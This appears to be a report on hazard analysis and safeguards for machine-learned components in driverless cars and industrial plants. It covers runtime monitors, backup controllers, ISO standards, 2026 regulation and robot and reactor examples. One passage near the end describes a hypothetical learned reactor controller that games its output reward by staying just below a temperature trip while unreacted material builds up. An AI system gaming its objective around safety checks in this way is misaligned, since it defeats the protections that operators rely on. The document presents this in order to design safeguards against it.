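| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Good outputs rejected | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
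| Error | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the wrong outputs, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. The wrong outputs they caught came from 9.7% of all images, and rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 8.2%. A pilot could therefore trust an output that passed all three monitors only slightly more than one from the unmonitored network. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the three types, so better ones should be possible.

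Results also varied with the kind of disturbance. The novelty monitor rejected every image to which the team added heavy noise. With a moderate blur resembling frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor missed about 85% of these errors.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored a detector that works with lidar. Their monitor reads statistics from the detector's inner layers over four successive frames and estimates whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor ahead of the car. This happened in 15% of the test frames. A more sensitive setting catches more of them but raises more false alarms:

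| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | Good frames that trigger an alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | over 90% |

At the 90% setting, four out of five alarms would be false. Yatbaz and colleagues tested one detector on one dataset, and they recommend the monitor only alongside other evidence. The monitor still did better than the detector's own confidence score, which was worse than guessing. Crowded frames probably contain more misses, but they are also more likely to contain an object the detector recognises with high confidence.

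This is a problem for the simplest form of safe failure, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that a classifier's confidence is unreliable where the training data contain few or no examples. They suggest that a person handle every rare combination of inputs, which works for a loan application but not for a car that has milliseconds to respond.

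A monitor that checks a written rule seems to do much better. The rule in *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) applied to any object within 30 metres that a detector had classified as a pedestrian, and required the detector's confidence to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In simulated driving, the monitor caught 29 of 31 failures and gave no false alarms in 100 runs with clear visibility.

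However, Yang and Wang counted as failures only violations of the rule that the monitor checks, so we can learn little from the result about people whom the detector never recognises. In both missed cases, the detector had mistaken the pedestrian for something else, such as a statue. They propose a further rule against classifying a real pedestrian as a statue, but a monitor in a car could apply it only if it could already distinguish real pedestrians from statues. They also calculate that zero false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. If a run lasted one minute, that would allow about two false alarms an hour.

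*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares fifteen monitors for controllers trained by trial and error, across six environments. The best monitor scored 0.958 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The lidar monitor scored 0.704 on the same scale, but on a different task.

Even an excellent monitor can raise mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of these while giving a false alarm in 1% of ordinary moments. Over a million moments, it would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Operators who receive about a hundred false alarms for every correct one will probably start to ignore all of them.

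### A simple controller in reserve

An alarm is useful only if something can respond to it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common arrangement with three parts: a capable controller whose behavior nobody can guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. The safe controller need not do the whole job and may only be able to brake to a stop.

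The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 33 metres to stop, but on a wet road that allows only 3 m/s² it needs 67. A fixed switching distance of 67 metres would be safe in both cases but would cause a lot of unnecessary braking on dry roads. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off for fixed boundaries in general, which take little computation to check but are too restrictive for many machines.

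Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured the cost in the simulator CARLA. Their backup finds obstacles in lidar data by geometry, without a learned model, and brakes to a stop when the learned driver has missed one. They made the learned driver miss a parked obstacle by replaying its commands from an empty road, ten times in each condition:

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs completed |
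|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 | 10 |
| With the backup | 0 | 1 |
| With a backup that receives lane positions | 0 | 7 |

The backup prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car for obstacles that were not in its way. Giving the backup lane positions from the learned driver prevented most of these unnecessary stops. Safety standards normally forbid a backup from using the learned part's output, because an error in the learned part could then disable the backup as well. Bansal and colleagues prove that their guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if lane detection neither provides input to the obstacle detector nor depends on it.

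That condition is too weak, because lane and obstacle detection can meet it while using the same camera, and low sun could then cause errors in both at once. Bansal and colleagues exclude such double failures from the guarantee, and their own formula shows that borrowing makes them more dangerous. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, so it does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the road.

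The backup sometimes fails even when the monitor switches to it in time. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 unsuccessful runs of a driving system with a backup. Late or missing detection contributed to only nine of them. The main weakness was the backup's limited ability to recover, for instance in dense traffic.

### Two channels that fail together

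Engineers can also install two detectors and slow the machine if either one finds a person. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to detect someone. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's failures have a cause that disables both. These shared causes alone produce a joint failure with probability

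$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The pair then fails a hundred times as often as the first calculation predicts. Halving each detector's separate failures would reduce the total failure rate by less than 1%, while halving the shared failures would nearly halve it. Engineers should therefore focus on making the channels different.

Learned components can share causes of failure that are easy to overlook. If two networks of different design are both trained on the original labels of the KITTI street scenes, both could learn to ignore the people the annotators missed. Using different sensors helps, but Zendel and colleagues found that spray can degrade camera and lidar together.

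A failure in one part can also make the next part less reliable. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) includes calculations that assume the driving software has a failure rate of one in a million after correct detection and one in 1,000 after a perception failure. With those rates, an engineer who used the lower one for both cases would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of 1,000.

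A team can measure the overlap by presenting the same demands to both detectors and counting the joint failures. If the detectors never fail together in about 30,000 representative demands, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that they fail together less than once in 10,000 demands. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million demands without a joint failure.

Some designs use disagreement between channels as an alarm. The monitor in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) compares different perception models, and a second monitor records unfamiliar scenes for retraining. The first evaluation was qualitative, so it gives no error rates. Comparison also cannot detect an error when both models make the same mistake.

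### Five hazards in a robot cell

The robot cell can show how these choices fit together. In this invented example, a learned controller also chooses the arm's path:

| Hazard | Failure mechanism | Candidate safeguard | Remaining risk | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm keeps full speed with a visitor within reach | Training images show only workers in orange vests | Laser scanner that slows the arm for any object | Dust blinds camera and scanner together | Joint failures in trials with varied clothing and dust |
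| Arm restarts with a worker still within reach | Detector loses a kneeling worker | More images of kneeling people; restart only by a button outside the cell | Colleague presses the button without looking | Miss rate for kneeling people; trials with two workers |
| Arm slows too late for an approaching worker | Overloaded processor delivers old distances | Monitor that stops the arm when a time stamp is too old | Worker approaches faster than the safety margin allows | Delays under full load; stopping distances |
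| Arm swings beyond its marked area | Reward favours a shorter path | Backup controller that brakes before the boundary; mechanical stop | Heavy load carries the arm past the braking point | Braking tests at full speed and load |
| Arm drops a heavy part near a worker | False alarm causes an abrupt stop | Gentler slowing for uncertain alarms; gripper that holds without power | Gentler slowing leaves less room if the alarm is real | False-alarm rate; grip tests during emergency stops |

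The extra images address only one reason the detector might lose track of the kneeling worker, while the restart button protects the worker whatever the reason. The button is the stronger safeguard, but it relies on a person, so the team needs both. The dropped part was hardly a hazard until the team added safeguards that stop the arm.

### When the safeguard is the danger

Any safeguard that acts on a machine can act at the wrong moment. A driverless car that stops for a false alarm may leave its passengers stationary in a fast lane. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre and Uber's one-second braking delay were meant as precautions, but both created hazards.

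A monitor helps only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose that in one year a fleet meets 100 dangerous moments, each with a 10% chance of an injury, and that a monitor catches 90 of them. It prevents nine injuries on average. If it also causes 10,000 unnecessary stops, each with a 0.1% chance of an injury, those stops cause ten injuries on average, and the fleet would be safer without the monitor.

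Besides improving the monitor, designers can make the car's response milder. If the car only slowed down at each alarm, and this reduced the chance of a false alarm causing an injury to 0.01%, the same 10,000 alarms would cause one injury. The milder response would be worthwhile as long as it still prevented more than one of the original nine. Bansal and colleagues' backup responded mildly to an obstacle in the next lane, releasing the accelerator instead of braking. The National Academies similarly recommend that a car slow down as it approaches an object it cannot identify at 100 metres. This gives the vision system a better view and leaves more time to stop.

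The objection is therefore a reason to analyse each safeguard as part of the machine, with its own unsafe commands and its own rows in the hazard list. The results will differ between machines even if the monitor is the same. A false alarm that stops a robot arm usually delays production by a few seconds, but the same alarm on a motorway could stop a car in front of a lorry.

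## How do hazard lists decide the safeguards in automated driving?

Once a car maker has listed a hazard, it has to decide how much effort the hazard deserves. For malfunctions, ISO 26262 bases this decision on three ratings:

| Rating | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | S1: light or moderate injuries | S3: injuries that people may not survive |
| Exposure (E) | E1: very rare situation | E4: situation that takes up more than a tenth of driving time |
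| Controllability (C) | C1: at least 99% of drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm | C3: fewer than 90% could |

The standard's table for converting these ratings into an integrity level, from A to D (the strictest), follows a simple sum:

$$S + E + C = 7 \to \text{A}, \quad 8 \to \text{B}, \quad 9 \to \text{C}, \quad 10 \to \text{D}$$

A hazard with a sum of 6 or less gets no level and needs only ordinary quality management. A hazard that injures nobody, or that people can generally control, also gets no level.

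Engineers then write a safety goal for the hazard, such as "the car brakes for a person in its path". Salay and colleagues explain that the hazard's integrity level applies to the goal and to every requirement derived from it. The level directly affects the choice of safeguards. In the edition they examined, the standard recommends graceful degradation, in which a system keeps working with reduced ability after a fault, at levels A and B, and highly recommends it at C and D. It makes no recommendation on independent parallel redundancy at A and B, recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D.

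### Missing and false braking

Suppose a software crash disables automatic emergency braking as a pedestrian steps out, or a faulty signal triggers full braking on a motorway with a lorry close behind. With invented but plausible ratings, the results are:

| Malfunction | At the wheel | S | E | C | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing braking | Attentive driver | 3 | 3 | 1 | A |
| Missing braking | Nobody | 3 | 3 | 3 | C |
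| False braking | Attentive driver | 3 | 3 | 3 | C |
| False braking | Nobody | 3 | 3 | 3 | C |

In the first row, nearly every driver who sees the pedestrian would brake without help. In the third row, the driver could override the brakes with the accelerator, but probably not before the lorry hits the car. Removing the driver therefore changes little in that case.

With a driver at the wheel, false braking is therefore more serious than failing to brake, which helps to explain why designers make driver assistance brake sparingly. In a driverless car the two malfunctions are equally serious, so braking sparingly is much harder to justify. Uber's one-second braking delay, described earlier, relied on an attentive operator. A partly automated car fits neither row exactly, because the C1 rating assumes that the driver is still watching the road.

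Analysts disagree about what controllability means when nobody is driving. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) defines it as the ability of "the driver or system" to prevent or mitigate the hazard. But according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard counts only the reactions of the driver and other road users. The narrower reading is safer because if a backup braking system counted towards controllability, it would lower the integrity level assigned to the hazard it is meant to prevent. Engineers could then build the backup to less strict requirements.

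The simple rules that Wu and colleagues compared with language models assign a controllability rating of C2 when there is no driver, which would give missing braking integrity level B instead of C. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes supporting the rating with evidence on what it calls transferability and predictability, gathered by injecting faults and studying how observers judge the car's behaviour. The standard's table would stay the same, and developers could not use the new value to relax an integrity level elsewhere in the safety case. A reviewer could at least see why a team chose C2 or C3.

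Exposure causes a different problem. Emergency swerves are meant for situations that almost never occur, and a situation rated E1 for exposure can reach level A at most, however deadly it is. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) found that some of its scenarios were rated A or needed no level, and concluded that the level alone could not determine the safety goal.

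Engineers can also change the ratings by changing how people use the vehicle. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) rates eight hazards of an unmanned depot vehicle at two speeds, with and without restrictions on people walking in the depot. To illustrate with invented ratings, a vehicle travelling at 25 mph among pedestrians might be rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives level D. Keeping people out could lower exposure to E2 and the level to B. Also keeping the speed below 10 mph could lower severity to S1, and quality management would then be enough. The fence and the speed limiter would provide much of the risk reduction otherwise required of the driving software at level D, so somebody has to make sure that the gate stays shut and the limiter works.

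### Hazards without a malfunction

None of this covers a detector that works as designed and still misses a person in reflective strips. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with such functional insufficiencies. It divides the situations a car may meet into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: pedestrian in ordinary clothing, for whom the car brakes in tests | Area 2: pedestrian in reflective strips, after tests have revealed the problem |
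| Unknown | Area 4: unusual costume that nobody has tried, but that the detector recognises | Area 3: reflective strips before anyone tested them |

Developers try to shrink area 2 (known hazardous scenarios) and area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios). They search for triggering conditions, judge whether the resulting risk is acceptable, and change the design if it is not. They then verify that the car handles the known scenarios safely and use broader testing and road driving to look for unknown ones, and they keep looking after the car goes on sale.

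ISO 21448 does not assign integrity levels. Developers instead set a limit on how often the unsafe behaviour may occur and work out what this requires of the car. Suppose the limit is one missed pedestrian in reflective strips per million hours of driving, and a car meets such a pedestrian once every 1,000 hours. If $p$ is the chance that it fails to brake, then

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times p \le \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le 0.001$$

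Developers have several ways to meet this limit. They could make the car brake for any large object crossing its path, even one it cannot classify, though this would cause more false alarms. They could add a thermal camera, which detects body heat. Or they could narrow the operational design domain to daylight. If the daylight restriction cut the encounters to one in 50,000 hours, $p$ could be as high as 0.05, but the car could not drive itself at night.

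The four areas apply to one version of the software at a time. Stopping for a school bus may have been in area 1 for Waymo's cars until the company changed its prediction software in September 2025. If so, the change would have moved some stops into area 3 without any event on the road to show it.

### Requirements for the data

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, connects both standards to learned components by extending the chain of requirements to the data and the training process. Developers derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the car, specify what the training and test data must contain, analyse how errors in the data could lead to unsafe outputs, and monitor the component in use. They also have to argue, with evidence, that the component is safe enough for its role.

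To show that the car meets the limit of $p \le 0.001$ for reflective strips, the team needs to test about 3,000 independent encounters with people wearing them, by the usual rule for tests without a failure. The car has to brake in every encounter. Frames from one video would not count as independent. The team would also need separate training examples that cover different distances, body sizes and kinds of strip.

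The accuracy a pedestrian detector needs to be safe depends on the car's speed and its other safeguards, so no general figure could exist, and ISO/PAS 8800 gives none. The document is also provisional, because ISO's rules require it to convert a publicly available specification into another kind of document or withdraw it within six years. ISO 26262 is also under revision.

### What a safety case has to contain

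UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, a structured argument that a particular machine is safe enough for a particular use. According to the National Academies, the safety case must support each claim with evidence and reasoning, and it covers design decisions, risk assessments, tests and safeguards. The third edition, from 2023, added material on driverless lorries.

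The standard has long lists of topics that developers must address or explain why they don't apply, but it sets no pass mark for the car's driving. For the school-bus hazard, a case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the car stays stopped while the bus's red lights are flashing.
- **Argument:** it recognises the lights, no other driving goal can override the stop, and remote staff cannot release the car by mistake.
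- **Evidence:** simulated stops with each software release, track tests with real buses, and trials in which assistants receive poor images.

Writing out the argument shows its weak points. Waymo's two known failure mechanisms, the wrong priority and the wrong answer from a remote assistant, would each invalidate a step in the argument.

UL 4600 also expects developers to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim no longer holds. One illegal bus passing would be enough to show that here, but for collisions developers need earlier signs. A European Commission paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, an index of UN working papers on vehicle rules, tested indicators on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for telling crashes from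 normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. These indicators are useful for spotting a trend across a fleet, but they would miss a car that drives carefully into a closed lane.

A safety case depends on the honesty and imagination of whoever writes it, so UL 4600 requires an independent assessment. But an assessor can miss a hazard that the developer also missed.

### Waymo's published practice

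Waymo has described its methods in unusual detail. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, a 2020 paper by Webb and colleagues, and *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, a 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues, divide the work into three layers. The safeguards below are Waymo's. The hazards are plausible entries, because the company has not published its list:

| Layer | Possible hazard | Safeguard |
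|---|---|---|
| Hardware and architecture | Main computer fails at speed | Second computer that can bring the car to a stop; backup steering, braking and power |
| Driving behaviour | Car responds too late when another vehicle cuts in | Collision-avoidance tests against a model of an attentive human driver |
| Operation in service | Car cannot interpret an unusual road layout | Remote staff who advise it; monitoring of the fleet |

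The hardware safeguards follow almost directly from the driverless ratings. After a computer failure, the car has to reach a safe stop by itself because nobody on board can take over, whereas a warning light might be enough if a person could still steer.

To test driving behaviour against a standard, Waymo built a model of a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2022 that, in reconstructions of fatal crashes, this model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The comparison is demanding, but it covers only kinds of crash that human drivers already have, so it could not have revealed the school-bus failure.

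*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, another paper by Favarò and colleagues, set out twelve criteria in 2025 for approving a software release, including predicted collision risk and compliance with traffic rules. These criteria are general, so their value depends on the specific situations that engineers test. A few months later, the release whose cars drove past school buses reached most of the fleet. If Waymo reviewed it in this way, the school-bus behaviour either did not appear in the tests or did not seem serious enough to stop the release.

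### The rules in December 2026

These standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. Governments are now adopting parts of the same approach:

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 on automated driving | Approved in June; not yet in force |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted in June; each country has to write it into its own rules |
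| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | In force; amended in March 2026 |
| US performance rule for automated driving | Planned |
| US voluntary guidance | Under revision; comments open until 31 July 2027 |
| US emergency-braking mandate | Due in September 2029; proposed delay to September 2031 |

UN Regulation 185 is due to take effect in January 2027, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected it to take effect within about a month. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. The parallel Global Technical Regulation takes effect only through national rules, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone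 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) amended the existing approval procedure.

Under the UN rules, automated cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a safety case, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also record safety data and report on the cars' performance after they go on sale. Japan's representative told the responsible UN forum that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) cautions that the rules are the start of a framework and do not validate the technology.

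The drafters are already working on gaps. At an October 2026 meeting, the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no provision for assessing them. It also suggested considering rules for what a car does when remote support fails to arrive, and examining remote assistance more broadly, which would include wrong answers such as the one in Austin. A Dutch proposal would regulate AI through the manufacturer's own processes, so that each model update would not need a new approval. Companies could then repair faults quickly, but Waymo's school-bus failure began with an update, so the manufacturer's checks on each release would have to be very good.

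The United States is moving towards tests for automated vehicles. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually intervenes afterwards, for example through recalls. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to define "behavioral competencies" with objective tests, so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements" (quoted in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Officials hope to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda listed it at the pre-rule stage, with a first request for comments planned for October 2026. In September the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promised the first competency standards for automated vehicles.

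A test with a pass mark is fair to manufacturers and hard to pass by argument alone, but it can cover only known situations. Audits and safety cases can also cover how manufacturers look for unknown ones, though an auditor may be judging little more than the quality of the paperwork. Regulators probably need both. The recalls are a good starting list of situations to test, and NHTSA's planned guidance already has chapters on work zones, remote assistance and emergency responders.

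Other American proposals remove or postpone requirements. NHTSA has proposed dropping the manual brake pedal for cars that no human will drive, and in October it proposed further equipment rules for such cars, including cyan lights (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*). Dropping the pedal removes a last safeguard, so the ratings for such a car should assume that no occupant can brake.

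In November NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced the proposed delay to the emergency braking requirement for ordinary cars. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports Morrison's reason, which was that the technology had not advanced as much as expected. The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and found it odd that the government was also speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking too.

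### Driving with a single network

Deriving requirements from hazards assumes that a car has parts to which engineers can assign those requirements. This assumption is doubtful in end-to-end driving, where one network turns sensor data into a planned path or steering commands.

In 2017, Salay and colleagues made what is still one of the clearest cases against using a single network. ISO 26262 relies on separate units that engineers can understand, test and combine. In a single network, Salay and colleagues argue, the unit "no longer exists". Even if engineers find a region of the network that seems to detect lanes, it may disappear when the network is retrained, so they would have no stable unit to which they could assign an integrity level for lane detection. The paper also cites work showing that a single network sometimes needs exponentially more training data than a system with programmed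 parts. It recommends that the standard not encourage the use of a single network.

Japan raised related concerns in the UN working group in October 2026. It acknowledged that single networks can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, which lowers costs. But it warned that investigators may be unable to see how the network reached a decision, reproduce a failure or find its root cause. Japan proposed identifying the issues first, then discussing whether such systems need special requirements, and only then amending the rules.

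In Waymo's school-bus recall, engineers found the wrong priority and corrected it within weeks. The critics fear that a single network would make such corrections harder. Engineers might have had to add examples of school buses, retrain the whole model and check that nothing else had changed.

*End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a 2024 survey by Chen, Wu, Chitta and colleagues, is probably the best general defence of the end-to-end approach. They point out that separately trained parts pursue separate goals. A detector trained for average accuracy gives a parked car behind a hedge the same weight as a child at the kerb, whereas joint training can adjust every part to improve the driving. They add that an end-to-end system need not be a black box, because it can produce intermediate outputs such as detected objects and predicted paths. Engineers can inspect these outputs but cannot assume that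 the system bases its plan on them, as the tests by Theodoridis and colleagues showed.

A stronger reply is that hazards are defined for the whole car. "The car closes on a person without braking" is the same hazard whether the software has one part or twenty, and a track test or simulation can check for it without examining the inside of the network. The UN rules also require assessment of the complete vehicle's performance. But whole-car testing needs enough runs in rare situations, and engineers must repeat much of this work after retraining. Separate parts reduce the work only if engineers can show that changing one doesn't affect the others, and the school-bus failure came from that kind of interaction.

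The defenders' other answer is a separate safety layer, which ISO 26262 formally allows for. Engineers may split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, and one permitted split assigns level D to one element and only quality management to the other. They could then assign level D to a simple, conventionally programmed layer and quality management to the network that drives the car. The simulations by Bansal and colleagues, described earlier, support this approach for stationary obstacles, though with needless stops.

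Whether a safety layer can work without machine learning depends on the hazard. A layer that measures distances can prevent the car from driving into a solid object without identifying the object. But it cannot recognise that a yellow bus has its red lights on, that a row of cones closes a lane or that an officer's raised hand means stop. A safety layer for these hazards would have to recognise lights, cones and gestures, so it would almost certainly need a learned component, with its own triggering conditions and data requirements.

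## How do hazard lists decide the safeguards in industrial automation?

In a factory, unlike on the road, a device that measures only a distance, a speed or a temperature can often prevent the worst hazards, because engineers control most of the surroundings and know the process in advance. They can fence off the site, train everyone who enters it and decide which materials arrive. Many machines also have a safe state, such as power off with the brakes applied, that a simple device can trigger without interpreting the scene.

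Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, a manufacturer must first list the hazards and estimate how severe and how probable the harm is. It must then choose safeguards in a fixed order, first removing hazards by design, then adding protective devices, and using warnings only for the risks that remain. Designers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", so a factory designer cannot easily rely, as Tesla does, on constant human supervision.

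Stopping a machine can be dangerous. If a chemical reaction releases heat, the reactor needs its stirrer and cooling pump, and a power cut that stops them can let the temperature rise out of control. An electromagnetic gripper drops its load when the current stops. The Regulation therefore exempts a machine from having an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk. Engineers have to choose a safe state for each hazard on the list, because cutting the power to a robot arm may protect a worker in its path but drop the load on a worker underneath.

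In the established pattern, the learned controller runs the process and a separate protective function overrides it at a fixed limit. This is the simplest form of the reserve controller described earlier. The protective function has its own sensor, logic, and brake or valve, so engineers can certify it without knowing anything about the learned controller.

### A robot cell with speed and distance limits

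For industrial robots, the limits come mainly from ISO 10218, which ISO revised thoroughly in 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from a company that sells machine-safety software, lists some of the safety functions in the new edition. Each has a default performance level, on a scale from a to e that grades how reliable the function must be:

| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
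|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous movement when someone presses the button | c |
| Protective stop | Ends hazardous movement when a device such as a laser scanner detects a person | d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below a set speed of at most 250 mm/s | d |

The automatic stop has a stricter level than the button, which makes sense because a button works only if someone notices the danger in time. Designers may depart from the defaults if they carry out and document a more comprehensive risk assessment.

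One way to let people work near a moving arm is speed and separation monitoring, in which the arm may move only as fast as the distance to the nearest person allows. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + b + m$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's walking speed, for which engineers usually take 1.6 m/s, and $v_r$ is the arm's speed. The system needs the time $t_r$ to react and the arm needs $t_s$ to stop, during which it covers the distance $b$. The margin $m$ allows for an outstretched hand and for measurement errors. Suppose that $t_r$ is 0.1 seconds, $m$ is 0.2 metres and the arm brakes at 3.33 m/s²:

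| Arm speed | Minimum distance to a person |
|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2.12 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.09 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.51 m |

A learned controller can command any path within these limits. If it commands 2 m/s while a worker is 1.5 metres away, the safety controller slows the arm, whatever caused the error.

If a learned camera system measures the distance and takes half a second longer than a scanner to detect a person, the minimum distance at 1 m/s grows by 1.3 metres, to 2.39 metres, and the cell may no longer fit in the hall. The formula also assumes that the system detects the person. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show that the system misses people less often than that, a team would need about three million hours without a miss, or 342 years in a single cell. Strictly, the limit applies to random hardware faults. The standards address design errors through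 rules for developing software, which are poorly suited to trained networks.

The other common method is power and force limiting, which permits contact as long as force and pressure stay below set values. Many robot cells that use this method have no fence. The pressure depends on the shape of the object the arm is holding, so an arm that is harmless when holding a foam block can injure someone when holding a screwdriver. A learned controller that selects which objects to pick up can therefore invalidate the risk assessment even if the arm stays within its speed limits.

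### A reactor with a temperature trip

In a hypothetical reactor, operators gradually add a raw material, which releases heat as it reacts. Above 110 °C, a second reaction begins that nobody could stop. A learned controller sets the feed rate and the cooling, and normally keeps the reactor at about 80 °C. If the temperature reaches 95 °C, an independent trip closes the feed valve and opens the cooling fully. The stirrer and the cooling pump run on emergency power, because switching them off would make the overheating worse.

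The trip stops the feed but cannot remove raw material that is already in the reactor and has not yet reacted. Suppose the cooling has failed, the valve takes long enough to close for the temperature to rise by 1 °C, and a whole uncooled batch would heat itself by 100 °C. If $u$ is the unreacted share of a batch, the highest temperature is

$$T_{\text{peak}} = 95 + 1 + 100\,u$$

With 8% unreacted, the reactor peaks at 104 °C, below the danger point, but with 20% unreacted it reaches 116 °C even though the trip works correctly.

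A reward for high output could cause the second case. The controller might learn to feed the reactor quickly while keeping it cool, well below the trip temperature. But a cool reaction is slow, so unreacted material builds up. Engineers could find this hazard by applying the guide word "more" to the amount of unreacted material. The safeguard is a second trip that stops the feed when the temperature is too low.

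The learned controller can also make an accident more likely by triggering its safeguard more often. If the old controller let the temperature reach the trip point once in ten years, and the trip fails once in 200 demands, the reactor runs away once in 2,000 years on average. A learned controller that saves energy by working close to the limit, and causes two demands a year, shortens that to 100 years, even though the trip is unchanged. The hazard list therefore needs an entry for how often the learned part triggers its safeguard, and the team should measure this during the trial period.

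### Learned controllers in working plants

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the best-known deployment, DeepMind's cooling system for Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and predicted the effects of many possible settings. It discarded settings that would break a safety limit or whose effects were too uncertain, and sent the best remaining ones to the data centre. The local control system checked them again before applying them. Operators could take over at any time, and control reverted to ordinary rules if the AI failed. Energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two other sites.

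The main hazard in this case is server overheating, which is expensive but seldom injures anyone, so a chemical plant is a harder test. In early 2022, a reinforcement learning controller from Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, ran a distillation column at a plant in Japan for 35 days. Operators had previously set the valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not balance the liquid level against the use of waste heat. Yokogawa trained the controller in a simulator and checked its decisions against past operating data before connecting it to the plant's control system. After about a year, the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted it permanently. Yokogawa reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control.

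In late 2025 Yokogawa announced that several such controllers were working together at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company said they had cut the use of steam and amine, a chemical that removes acid gases, by 10% to 15%.

These results are good evidence that learned controllers can save energy in real plants, but weak evidence that the controllers are safe by themselves. By the rule of three, thirty-five days without a dangerous error would rule out only error rates above one in 280 hours, and a full year would rule out rates above one in 2,900 hours. Safety has to come from the limits and trips around the controller. The companies published their savings but not how often a limit or trip had to intervene, and an engineer at another plant would need that figure for the calculation above.

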